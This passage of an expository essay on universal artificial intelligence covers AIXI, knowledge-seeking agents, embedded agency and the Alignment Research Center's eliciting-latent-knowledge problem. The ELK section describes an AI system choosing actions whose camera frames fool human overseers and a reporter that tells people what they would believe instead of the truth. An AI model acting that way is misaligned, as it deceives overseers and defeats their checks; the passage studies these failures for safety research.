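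Regret is a stricter standard here because it compares the agent's total reward with that of a policy that knew the environment from the start. Leike and colleagues prove that the regret of Thompson sampling grows more slowly than time, so its average regret per step goes to zero, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. The trap violates this condition. Under the robot's own weights, Thompson sampling earns 0.4 a step in the long run, compared with 0.5 for staying. This method gives up expected reward for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the prior, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much one trusts the prior.

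### Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

Orseau proposed a more radical change in 2011. His agent has no reward at all and values only what it learns. It can use AIXI's equation, with the sum of rewards replaced by the log loss of the future responses:

−log₂ ξ(future responses | past, actions).

The average of this quantity is the entropy of the responses, so the agent seeks the observations it is least able to predict. Staying beside the charger has an entropy of zero. Moving yields 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6, which gives an entropy of about 0.97 bits, so this robot moves immediately.

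However, it fails when there is noise. Suppose the robot can also watch someone toss a fair coin. Each toss has an entropy of 1 bit, slightly more than moving does, and the coin never becomes easier to predict, so the robot watches it forever.

In 2013 Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter replaced entropy with information gain. As *AIXIjs* defines it, this is the entropy of the agent's weights before a response minus their entropy afterwards, where the entropy of the weights is −Σ w_ν log₂ w_ν. The expected gain from an action a is

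Σ_ν w_ν × E_ν[log₂(ν(e | a) / ξ(e | a))],

where e is the response and E_ν is the average over the responses that environment ν would give. The logarithm is the mixture's log loss minus that of ν. The agent therefore chooses the actions on which it expects the most regret relative to the true environment. Every environment in the example gives heads a probability of one half, so the coin offers no gain. Moving offers 0.97 bits, which is all that the robot has left to learn.

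The same agent has good reason to be careful with traps. Suppose a drawer beside the charger contains a card that is equally likely to be red or black. If the robot looks in the drawer and then moves, it expects 1.97 bits. If it moves first, it can return for the card only in the safe environment, so it expects 0.97 + 0.4, or about 1.37 bits. It therefore opens the drawer before moving.

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) measures the gain by the relative entropy between the new weights and the old. This agrees with the entropy definition on average, but the two can differ for a single response. Suppose the weights of two environments are 0.9 and 0.1, and a surprising response changes both to 0.5. The entropy definition gives a gain of −0.53 bits, a loss of knowledge, because the agent is now less certain. Relative entropy gives a gain of 0.74 bits, because the agent has learned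 that its old confidence was misplaced.

Leike and Hutter report in their paper on computability that the entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents are both strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments. The information-seeking agent expects to gain information as long as some course of action would distinguish two environments that both still have weight. The robot that stayed beside its charger never reached the point where no action offers such a gain. At that point, the remaining environments agree about what would follow from anything the agent could still do, including actions it never takes.

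Leike and Hutter add that the entropy-seeking agent's mixture has to be rescaled to sum to one. Programs that stop producing output can leave some probability missing, and the agent may then fail to take the only action that distinguishes the environments.

According to *AIXIjs*, knowledge in this theory is an objective quantity once someone has chosen the prior and the set of environments. It means knowing which observations would follow from each possible course of action, including whether moving is safe. This is more than AIXI needs to know. But if two environments respond identically to every sequence of actions, no action can change their relative weights, so the information-seeking agent gains nothing by trying to tell them apart.

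## Whether accurate prediction is knowledge of the world behind the observations

Two environments that respond identically to everything an agent can do may still differ in ways that its sensors miss. One might contain a diamond where the other contains a photograph of a diamond. Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022), the post in which he described knowledge as the ability to predict observations, argues that the predictive account has no room for such differences. The argument has four steps:

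1. The hypotheses of Solomonoff induction and AIXI are black boxes. Both theories use only what a program outputs, and neither offers a way to look inside and see what the system thinks.
2. For such a learner, the obvious meaning of "true" is correct prediction, which means generalising correctly from past observations to future ones.
3. Truth in this sense concerns only the learner's own observations, so it doesn't apply to statements about people or external objects. Demski calls this solipsistic, and names it a first-person perspective.
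4. Each learner develops its own language for its observations, and different learners have different sensors. It isn't clear what translating one learner's beliefs into another's would even mean.

Demski illustrates the last step with directions. "Left" and "right" depend on which way the speaker is facing, unlike "west" and "east". He calls language like "west" and "east", which passes easily from one agent to another, a third-person perspective. Suppose two machines have cameras that face each other across the room with the vase, and a third has only a microphone. If the vase falls off the table at noon, it falls on the left in one camera's frames and on the right in the other's, and the microphone records a crash. All three machines might predict their own input perfectly, but their scores wouldn't show that they had predicted the same event.

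Demski accepts judging hypotheses by their predictive accuracy as a way to learn. He objects only to the further claim that truth is nothing more than successful prediction, so his objection does not apply to the regret bound or the convergence theorem.

His first step needs some care, because anyone could in principle print out a program and study it. But the theory has no rule for deciding what each part of a program represents. A defender could reply that good predictors have to represent an external world. A more complete reply would also explain how someone could find that representation in the program.

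### Two programs for one vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes the camera's frames so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the frames that would follow. The system searches for actions whose predicted frames look good to people. The danger is that a picture of the diamond held in front of the camera would look just as good to them as the diamond itself.

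Suppose the predictor is Solomonoff's and two programs fit all the frames. One is 100 bits long and simulates a diamond on a pedestal, and the other is 103 bits long and simulates a picture in front of the lens. Their starting weights are 2^(−100) and 2^(−103), so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the diamond. If the programs have the same output forever, no frame changes the odds, and they are still 8 to 1 after a million years.

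These odds depend on the choice of universal machine, which is a reason not to read them as the predictor's probability of 8/9 that the diamond is there. Another machine might make the picture program three bits shorter than its rival, which would reverse the odds. More frames eventually bring the two machines' predictions of future frames together, but no frame will settle their disagreement about the diamond. Somebody also has to recognise the 100-bit program as the one with a diamond in it, and they can't tell that from its output.

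Even when nobody could tell from the camera image alone whether the diamond is still there, the predictor can contain that information. Christiano and colleagues worry about a case in which a sequence of actions would let a robber put up the picture and leave with the diamond. Suppose the predictor correctly predicts a flicker as the picture goes up and a perfectly still image afterwards. Programs that don't model the picture get the flicker wrong and lose their weight. Christiano and colleagues argue that such a predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering, because otherwise it could not have predicted what the camera would show once it stopped showing the room. But a person watching the predicted frames sees only a diamond. They call the problem of getting the predictor's information out eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

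### The translator and the simulator

The starting proposal is to train a second component, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand. The hope is that a reporter trained on those situations will also answer honestly about the rest.

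Christiano and colleagues examine this hope by assuming that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables, with arrows that show which depend on which, and probabilities for each dependence. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever is at that point.

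One possible reporter, the direct translator, searches the predictor's points for those that form the diamond and checks whether they lie inside the vault. Another, the human simulator, takes only the frames and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Predicted frames | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
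| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber puts up a crooked picture and takes it | Picture with a visible edge | No | No |
| A robber puts up a perfect picture and takes it | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include the first three cases, because people can tell what happened in them. Both reporters answer all three correctly, so they have the same training loss. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator has a lower loss, because it reproduces those mistakes. The reporters differ only in the last case, where people would give the wrong label.

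*Prizes for ELK proposals* explicitly assumes that both nets reflect some underlying reality and that a map between them exists. ELK therefore starts from a more favourable position than Demski's first-person learner. The difficulty is getting training to find the right translation between the nets.

### Attempts to favour the translator

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a kind of game. A builder proposes a method, and a breaker tries to describe a possible world where it fails. The method passes only if the breaker can't find such a world, even an unlikely one.

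The builder can first improve the data by having the person who plans a theft label it, since the planner knows more about it than someone who watches. Suppose the planner exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the vault's software, and the observer checks only three others. A reporter that simulates the observer will then get the case wrong. But the breaker can describe a reporter that simulates a more careful human who checks all hundred. This reporter passes the test but still misses an attack that relies on physics unknown to humans.

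AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but the training process that produced the predictor may discover some things far more easily than anything resembling human science could. People might instead adopt whatever Bayes net predicts the frames best. In the worst case, that net has no variable for diamonds or robbers, so people could use it to label only the frames.

The builder can also penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the translator only has to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. The more those concepts differ, the larger the translator has to be. Suppose the human simulator takes a million bits. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translator might take only 10,000 bits. If the predictor represents physical fields, the translator has to reconstruct atoms, molecules and finally diamonds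 from them, which might take two million bits, and the penalty would then wrongly favour the human simulator.

A penalty on computing time faces a similar counterexample, though Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about it because the translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. Another idea is to reward reporters that rely on early stages of the predictor's computation, before it has worked out the final frames. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who first installs a perfect picture and steals the diamond only if the picture works, so what people will believe is already settled when the robber decides whether to steal.

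The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an honourable mention to a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical camera frames. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other someone has stolen the diamond and hacked the camera. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so one can reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But rewarding different answers is not enough by itself, because a reporter could base them on some other difference between the two worlds.

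In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding why it is difficult. A few years later, the research group EleutherAI's project page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, still describes the problem as open. Its everyday version of the vault is a language model that learns to predict text. Because people often write false things, the most likely continuation is not always true. EleutherAI builds on a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that searches a model's internal activity for a signal that gives opposite answers to a claim and its negation. This requirement is sensible, but a signal for what people believe could meet it as well as a signal for what is true.

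### A world program and an observer program

The vault story assumes that the predictor represents a robber and a diamond. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives a reason to expect something of the kind from short programs. He splits a hypothesis into two parts. A world program q outputs an entire universe as one long string. An observer program s reads that string and extracts what one observer, such as a video camera, receives. Among the pairs that reproduce the observations so far, Hutter selects the one with the smallest total length,

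Length(q) + Length(s).

The second term excludes theories that predict nothing because they contain everything. Counting upwards in binary and joining the numbers gives 110111001011101111…, a string that contains every finite string, including any finite record of our universe. A tiny program can produce this string, but the observer program would have to specify where in it the record of our universe is, which takes about as many bits as writing out the record.

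In an ordinary universe, specifying where the observer is takes far fewer bits than specifying the physics. Hutter guesses that known physics would fit into a program of about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits. It takes about 75 bits to pick out the Sun from all the stars that have ever existed, 3 bits to pick out the Earth from the eight planets, and 33 bits to pick out one person from 7 billion. The total is 111 bits, less than a thousandth of the length of the physics program. The estimate leaves out the workings of the eye or the camera, and the random events that physics doesn't predict. Even so, it shows how a universe full of galaxies that nobody will ever visit can be part of the shortest explanation of what one camera records.

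Hutter compares astronomical models in the same way. A Sun-centred model needs a longer observer program than an Earth-centred one, because it has to convert orbits around the Sun into positions in our sky. If both models fit the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred one is better only if its world program is shorter by more bits than the conversion adds. Its greater accuracy also counts in its favour, because an inaccurate model needs extra bits to correct its errors.

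He also suggests, cautiously, that a non-trivial world program in the best pair might be evidence of an objective reality. But the total length doesn't determine where the world ends and the observer begins. Merging q and s gives one program that outputs the observations directly. That program could serve as q, with an s that merely copies its input, or as s, with a q that does nothing. Either change adds at most a fixed number of bits, and which version is shortest depends on the universal machine.

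The merged program still computes the galaxies to produce the frames, though, so Hutter's argument makes it plausible that a good predictor represents a world. But the argument doesn't show how to find the diamond in that world. People can test an observer program by comparing its output with the camera's frames. To learn whether the diamond is in the vault, they would need a third program, equivalent to the reporter in the vault example, that reads the universe string and outputs "yes" or "no". The camera has recorded no such answers to compare with this program's output, so Hutter's rule can't select it.

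Hutter would probably not be troubled by this. He accepts a string of bits as the only observation and regards all higher concepts people build from it as "imagination". He thinks accounts of knowledge as justified true belief need stronger and more disputable assumptions. But he also assumes an objective world that is independent of any observer, so he doesn't claim to derive that world from the bits.

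### Things implied but never observed

Yudkowsky makes a more direct case for believing in unobserved things in his 2008 essay "Belief in the Implied Invisible". Suppose a spaceship travels so far away that, because the universe is expanding, no signal from it can ever reach Earth again. Yudkowsky argues that people on Earth should believe the ship still exists, because the simplest laws that fit their observations apply everywhere and imply that the ship flies on. A rule that makes ships vanish at a certain distance would have to be added to those laws.

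If that rule takes 30 extra bits, the odds are about a billion to one in favour of the ship still existing, and no later observation can change them. Fixed odds looked like a defect in the vault example, but here they express a sensible belief and are the best answer to the charge of solipsism. Someone deciding whether to send colonists on the ship needs to know whether the colonists will go on living, even though no telescope at home will ever show it.

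The belief still depends on the choice of prior in a way that predictions do not. The universal prior penalises only a program's length, so it favours a program that keeps simulating the ship over one that needs extra code to stop. Stopping saves computing time, however, so a prior that also penalised running time could favour the program that stops. Observations could never show which prior was better.

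If a predictor's knowledge consists only of its predictions, that knowledge can't include the billion-to-one odds on the ship. Those odds are a ratio of weights, and different weights can produce identical predictions, as they did when the universal mixture was included among its own hypotheses. Someone who equates knowledge with prediction can count the weights as knowledge too, but then knowledge is no longer just the ability to predict observations.

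Yudkowsky's reader can easily extract the answer because physicists wrote the laws and know which symbols stand for a ship. Nobody wrote the programs in the universal prior, so a person given one without a key to its encoding would have to work out which bits described the ship before finding out what happened to it.

### A shared world derived from first-person induction

Demski treats solipsism as an objection, but the physicist Markus Müller deliberately starts from the first-person view. *Law without law* (Müller, 2017) does not assume an external world. It describes an observer's state as a finite string of bits containing all its memories and current observations. Müller's single postulate is that universal induction fixes the chances of what any observer will see next. These chances are objective, so an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of experiencing a fall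 even if it is too simple to believe anything.

Müller then derives the appearance of a world. For any computable distribution μ, he proves that the probabilities of what the observer will see next converge to those given by μ with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)), which is larger for simpler laws. A short program for μ starts in a simple state and computes increasingly complicated ones, and a "locator function", similar to Hutter's observer program, reads the observer's state out of them. An observer, Alice, can predict what she will see by modelling this process. She may call the process her universe and its simple initial state the Big Bang. Müller says that hitting her head on a brick will still hurt, but he regards the universe as only a useful tool for predicting her observations.

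When Alice meets Bob, her world gives certain chances to what happens next in the brain of the Bob she sees, and Müller's postulate gives chances to what Bob himself will experience. If the two differ, Alice might be almost certain to see Bob watching the sun rise tomorrow while Bob is likely to experience something else. Müller proves that, with probability 1 according to Alice's world, the two sets of chances converge as Bob's record grows. This follows from Solomonoff's convergence theorem because the chances in Alice's world form a computable distribution.

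The proof assumes that Bob survives forever in Alice's world and never forgets anything. It also has little bearing on a Bob with a very simple state. Suppose that specifying the laws of Alice's world and Bob's place in it takes 1,000 bits, but Bob's state can be described in 100. His state then contains too little information to single out her world, and simpler hypotheses largely determine what he is likely to experience next. Müller calls such a Bob a "probabilistic zombie", because the Bob that Alice sees no longer reflects what any corresponding observer is likely to experience. Müller supports this claim about simple states with an informal argument, not a proof.

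Müller shows that a first-person theory can lead to agreement between observers, which the third step of Demski's argument might seem to exclude. But his theorem assumes a function that locates Bob's state inside the process, and it doesn't show how Alice could discover that function. The function would have to supply the translation that Demski found unclear.

The theory also doesn't settle the choice between the diamond and the picture. Müller accepts that several equally short programs may generate the same observations, and that Alice is free to choose among descriptions of her world that predict equally well. He conjectures only that the number of shortest programs has a fixed limit.

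Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, restates the view for non-specialists and describes the objective external world as an approximation that the theory predicts. The revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) withdraws some earlier claims as too strong and treats the view as an active research programme that has yet to solve the puzzles it addresses.

### Is empirical adequacy enough?

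The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives what looks like the most principled defence of a predictive standard. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he argues that science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that all their claims about observable things are true. A physicist can use the theory of electrons, and fully accept it as empirically adequate, without believing that electrons exist. If empirical adequacy is enough for science, it seems unreasonable to demand more of a predictor.

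But van Fraassen counts much more than a camera's input as "observable". He includes anything people could perceive with their unaided senses in the right circumstances. His example is a mouse behind the wall. Someone who hears scratching at night and finds cheese missing should conclude that there is a mouse, and not merely that the scratching and the thefts will continue. The mouse is observable even if nobody sees it, and so is the diamond. The diamond program and the picture program predict the same frames, but a person standing in the vault could see which of them was right, so they can't both be empirically adequate. A predictor that meets van Fraassen's standard must therefore know about the diamond, though it can be ignorant of electrons.

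A defender of the predictive account could require the predictor to forecast everything that a suitably placed observer would see, including the view from behind the picture. This requirement would distinguish the two programs, and adding it probably gives the best version of the account. AIXI's conditional predictions partly meet it, since they cover observations that would follow from actions the agent never takes.

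In practice, the wider measure needs more sensors. Christiano and colleagues consider installing many cameras that watch one another. They think independent sensors are worth having, but they doubt that more cameras would stop a sufficiently capable system from finding plans that fool all of them at once, because each added camera only produces more frames that have to look right.

The wider measure also loses the main advantage of log loss, which is that people can calculate it from the recorded frames alone. There is no record of what people would have seen from places where nobody stood. To say which places matter, someone has to describe the vault, the picture and the space behind it in terms that don't depend on the camera, and the predictor's score can't provide that description.

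## An agent that stands outside the world it predicts

A full description of the vault would include the machine that watches it, down to the chip that makes its predictions. AIXI's hypotheses cannot include that chip, because each one describes how an environment responds to actions that come from outside it. Critics call this assumed separation between the agent's computation and the world the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who held that mind and body are different substances. *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) extends the comparison by likening hardware to the pineal gland, which Descartes thought turned mental events into physical ones. A software agent needs hardware to turn its program into behaviour, so how well the program performs depends on something outside the program.

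*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only on the screen, acts on it only through the controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, so she can improve or damage the parts she thinks with. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but any real machine is part of its world, as Emmy is.

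### Why no hypothesis contains AIXI

The argument has three steps:

1. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is an environment whose probabilities a program can at least approach from below.
2. AIXI's own choices are harder to compute. Meulemans and colleagues note that if AIXI plans over an infinite future, its choices are not even limit-computable. A version that settles for nearly optimal actions is limit-computable, but no program can approach its choices from below.
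3. An environment with a working AIXI inside it would have to compute those choices, so it is not among the hypotheses.

AIXI could still learn a lot about the computer it runs on, for instance by looking in a mirror. But none of its hypotheses describes this computer as running AIXI, so no evidence could lead it to that conclusion. Likewise, if two AIXI agents share a room, neither agent's hypotheses include the other, so Solomonoff's convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that they will learn to predict each other.

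Limiting the computation doesn't remove the problem. AIXItl considers programs of up to l bits, but its own program is longer than l.

### The falling anvil

In 2014 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the boundary would lead a real robot to destroy itself. Suppose a robot runs AIXI and earns rewards for scientific discoveries. It considers what it might observe after dropping an anvil on its own chip, but never considers that its observations might stop, so it drops the anvil to see what happens.

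Bensinger argued that it would not help to include programs that stop among AIXI's hypotheses. A program that fits the data so far and then stops when the anvil lands needs extra instructions to stop. AIXI has never experienced a stop, so it has no evidence to favour this program over shorter ones that keep going.

Three AIXI specialists responded anonymously. One of them saw no real difference between an end to all observations and a black screen with the lowest reward forever, which AIXI can predict. The specialist said that a robot that has never seen an anvil fall might make a fatal mistake, but so might any learner, including a child, and people could teach the robot with low rewards before it tried anything dangerous. The specialist also argued that if someone rewires the robot so that from step 718 one action has the effect of another, the result is a different computable environment,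 which AIXI can learn.

The specialist is right that AIXI can represent these outcomes. A program that simulates the laboratory and reads the voltage on the camera's cable will output a black screen once the anvil cuts the cable, without any special instruction to stop. What AIXI lacks is evidence about its own chip. Compare two rules that a hypothesis might contain:

| Rule | Steps with the chip intact | After the anvil crushes the chip |
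| --- | --- | --- |
| The arm always follows AIXI's actions | Fits | AIXI can still move the arm |
| The arm follows AIXI's actions while the chip is intact | Fits | AIXI has no further influence |

AIXI has only received observations while its chip was working, so both rules fit all its data. If the second rule takes ten more bits, AIXI favours the first by 1,024 to 1. It might then expect that it could still push the anvil away after the anvil had crushed its chip. A person avoids this mistake by assuming that their brain works like other people's, but AIXI has no hypothesis in which its reasoning happens in the chip.

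### Changes that no action can make

Nate Soares, of the same institute, gave examples in 2014 that don't involve destruction. In one game, a robot called Rob carries cargo worth $1 and another called Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will trade only if the first eight slots of Rob's memory contain a simple program that is certain to hand over Rob's cargo. A short, fixed program can win this game, but AIXItl can't, however long it trains, because it controls only the slot that holds its next action. Soares accepts that an AIXI outside the game could design a winning robot, but argues that the agent fails when it has to run inside the game.

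In another game, Rob can cooperate with Omega or do a long computation to find a way to exploit it. The payoffs are as follows:

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rob cooperates | 2 each | 1 each |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | 1 each |

Omega defects whenever Rob's chip heats up. AIXItl runs a vast number of programs before every action, so its chip always heats up and it gets a payoff of 1 every time.

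AIXItl's predictions in this game could still be perfect. After enough rounds, it would correctly expect Omega to defect. But it doesn't know that Omega would cooperate if Rob computed less, because AIXI's knowledge consists of predictions about what would follow each of its possible actions, and computing less is not one of those actions. AIXItl has no experiment that would reveal the effect of its own heat, whereas the robot beside the charger could have learned whether moving was safe by trying it.

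### A world larger than the agent

AIXI deals with uncertainty by holding a complete model of every possible environment. An agent inside its world can't hold even one, because a complete model of the world would include the agent itself in every detail. If the agent has n bits of memory, that memory has 2^n possible states. A world that contains this memory and one more bit has twice as many, so the memory can't have a different state for each state of the world.

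*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that are patterns inside a larger computation. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells that change colour according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The grid can run any program, so a finite block of cells can act as an agent, and the grid around it is always larger. Lewandowski and colleagues score an agent by how complex its future behaviour is and how predictable that behaviour is from its past experience. An agent of any size scores worse if it stops learning. They still judge the agent by prediction, but they want it to keep learning new predictions, whereas Solomonoff's theorem describes predictions that converge.

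If the agent is too small to contain the true hypothesis, realizability fails. The regret bound still holds, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that, among other problems, the weights may never settle. Suppose a learner considers only two coins, one that lands heads with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and the real coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail halves them. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds are around 2^100 to 1 in favour of one of the coins. Later flips will eventually reverse those odds. The learner spends most of its time almost certain of a false hypothesis, yet its average log loss is only about 1.085 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for someone who knows the coin is fair.

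Conclusions about causes and estimates of latent variables, the quantities in a model that nobody observes, can also be badly wrong. These errors may hardly affect a predictive score. The existing guarantees for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability.

It isn't obvious that an ideal like AIXI can be adapted to embedded agents. In the comments on *Embedded World-Models*, the online version of one part of Demski and Garrabrant's essay, a reader argues that any averaging over programs that a real machine can do is itself another program, so Solomonoff's theory describes only the extra benefit of averaging in ways that no machine can. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory for understanding agents, whether or not anyone can run it, and they think that embedded agents face different kinds of problems from AIXI's.

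### Bridge hypotheses

A bridge hypothesis is a rule that links physical states to an agent's observations. A simple one might be "dot 40 of the frame is white when the voltage on wire 40 is above 1 volt". An agent with such rules could model the physical world separately from how its own experience arises from it. If someone swapped two wires, the agent would need to change only its bridge hypotheses.

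AIXI can never revise its single bridge, the assumption that it observes whatever the environment's program prints next. Hutter's observer program, which reads one camera's frames out of a simulated universe, comes closer to a bridge hypothesis but covers only the inputs. A complete bridge would also identify the physical process that carries out the agent's reasoning. The agent could then infer that crushing its chip would end its observations and that a faster chip would improve its predictions.

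Bensinger called for a prior that favours simple physics combined with simple bridges, but he had no formal version. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this is the right structure because it makes the agent describe the world as if from outside. They also doubt that babies learn this way.

Another response is that agents need no special bridges. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, so a physical computer that really is running a search for such numbers will never find any. An agent's decision is likewise a fact about what a certain program outputs. Whether a robot is running the agent's program would then be the same kind of question as whether the computer is running the search.

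### Death or ignorance

The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, and the missing probability could represent the end of its observations. In the toy case with a program that printed 1111 and stopped, the predictor assigned probability 137/142 to a 1, 1/142 to a 0, and the remaining 4/142 to neither. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that an agent's missing probability is its estimate of its chance of dying at that step.

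Programs that have stopped contribute no reward to AIXI's equation, so death counts as a reward of 0 forever. Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore turn death from the worst outcome into the best, even though it doesn't change the agent's preferences between lives of equal length. Suppose the robot beside its charger receives a reward of 0.5 per step for ten steps, and pulling a lever would end its observations at once. Staying is worth 5 and pulling the lever is worth 0, so the robot stays. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, staying is worth −5 and the robot pulls the lever, which is still worth 0.

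Martin and his colleagues also prove that the agent becomes more confident of surviving the longer it lives. Suppose it starts with equal weights on a safe environment and one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. It initially estimates a 5 per cent chance of dying at the next step. After 20 steps, this estimate falls to about 1.1 per cent, because the agent had only a 12 per cent chance of surviving that long in the deadly environment. The inference is sound, but the agent can never observe its own death, which would be the evidence against the safe environment.

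In 2025 Cole Wyeth and Hutter argued in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the missing probability can just as naturally be read as ignorance. On this reading, a program that stops printing provides no prediction of what comes next. The probability of a 0 in the toy case is then between 1/142 and 5/142. A cautious agent can calculate its expected reward by assigning the missing 4/142 to whichever outcome is worst for it.

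Suppose a 0 pays 10 dollars and a 1 pays 20. If the missing probability represents death, which pays nothing, the expected payment is about 19.37 dollars. If it represents ignorance, a cautious agent assigns it to the 0, the lower payment, and expects about 19.65 dollars. Subtracting 30 dollars from both payments lowers the cautious agent's expectation by exactly 30, so shifting all payments by the same amount doesn't change its choices.

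The ignorance reading removes the odd result about the lever but leaves nothing in the theory to represent death. The death reading is weak because the missing probability comes from programs that stop, and nothing ties their stopping to the destruction of the chip. Neither reading supplies a bridge hypothesis.

### Predicting one's own actions

Meulemans and colleagues remove part of the boundary between agent and environment by making the agent predict its own actions as well as its inputs. In their theory, a hypothesis is a "universe", a distribution λ over whole sequences a₁e₁a₂e₂…, where each a is an action and each e is the environment's response, an observation with its reward. The agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture ρ of such universes, just as ξ is a weighted mixture of semimeasures. The probability ρ(a | past) is the agent's model of itself, and ρ(e | past, a) is its model of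 the environment. In the main version, the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward according to its model of the environment, and updates the weights after each action and each response.

An agent that models itself as part of the world treats its own actions as evidence about that world. Suppose two robots run similar programs, and the first gives equal weight to two possible universes. In one, each robot presses a button with probability 0.9, and in the other, with probability 0.1. Before acting, the first robot gives a probability of 0.5 that the second will press. After it presses its button, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the probability rises to 0.82. AIXI would still assign 0.5, because its actions never change its weights.

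The definition requires every finite sequence to have positive probability under ρ. Demski and Garrabrant give an example of what goes wrong otherwise. An agent that is certain it will take a 5-dollar bill can't work out the expected value of taking a 10-dollar bill instead, because the calculation divides by the probability of that action, which is zero.

The main prediction theorem concerns the true universe υ, which is the real environment combined with the agent's actual policy. If ρ dominates υ, so that it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of υ's probability, then with probability 1

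D(ρ, υ | past) → 0,

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that ρ and υ give to any future event. In other words, an agent whose mixture dominates the true universe learns to predict both its surroundings and itself.

The assumption is hard to satisfy because υ depends on ρ. The agent calculates its policy from its beliefs, so changing the prior changes the universe it has to predict. A mixture of ordinary programs fails for the same reason as before, since no program can approach the resulting agent's choices from below.

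Meulemans and colleagues therefore give the programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can. A program can use the oracle to check whether ρ(b | h) is greater than p, where b is the next bit and h is the sequence of bits so far. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists, which isn't obvious because ρ is itself a mixture of the programs that consult the oracle.

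The reflective oracle, an earlier design that answers questions about individual programs, avoids contradiction by sometimes answering at random. A program could ask whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then do the opposite of what the answer predicts, making any definite answer false. If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and there is no contradiction. The new oracle may also answer at random when the probability in question equals p.

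With the reflective oracle, agents that plan over an infinite future belong to their own hypothesis class, but the oracle can assign missing probability to either bit arbitrarily. The new oracle leaves that probability missing, but it requires all agents to share one prior and limits how often a program can consult it. The result for the new oracle covers agents that look further ahead and calculate more accurately over time, though nobody could build either these agents or the ones that plan over an infinite future.

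A universe can describe the robot's chip as the source of its actions, so the anvil no longer needs a special rule, and it would take extra code for the actions to continue after the chip is crushed. But the theorem covers only the long run, and a robot drops an anvil on its chip only once. Good prediction doesn't guarantee good choices here either. Meulemans and colleagues use a dogmatic prior to prove that an agent that always plans a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to reach its best policy, even if its predictions meet the theorem's assumption.

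In this theory, knowledge is still predictive success, and D measures how far the agent falls short of it. The agent has more to predict than AIXI does, but a hypothesis still gains or loses weight only through one agent's actions and observations, so the choice between the diamond and the picture remains unresolved.

### Physics and the programs it runs

Vanessa Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021) makes a deeper change by using hypotheses about the physical world and the outputs of programs, with no special place for the agent's input. Receiving an observation means that the physical world runs the agent's program with that observation as input. If an anvil crushes the chip, the program no longer runs there, but the hypothesis can still describe what happens afterwards.

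In an infra-Bayesian approach, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. This helps an agent that is smaller than its world, because a hypothesis can be true without describing the whole world. For example, the set can contain every distribution in which every second bit repeats the bit before it, with no restriction on the other bits.

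Let Γ be the set of all possible assignments of outputs to programs, and Φ the set of possible physical states. A hypothesis Θ is a set of distributions over pairs (y, φ), with y in Γ and φ in Φ. The probabilities in each distribution may sum to less than one, and lowering any of them gives another distribution in Θ.

The hypothesis doesn't directly say which programs physics runs. The bridge transform, Br(Θ), works this out by adding a third element α, a set of assignments that includes y. These are the assignments that the physical world leaves open. If a program has the same output in all of them, physics has settled that output, and the theory counts the program as having run. A distribution θ over triples (y, α, φ) belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

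1. θ gives positive probability only to triples in which y is in α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, replace y with s(y), discard the probability of any triple in which s(y) is not in α, and ignore α. The resulting distribution over pairs must belong to Θ.

In symbols, the second condition is

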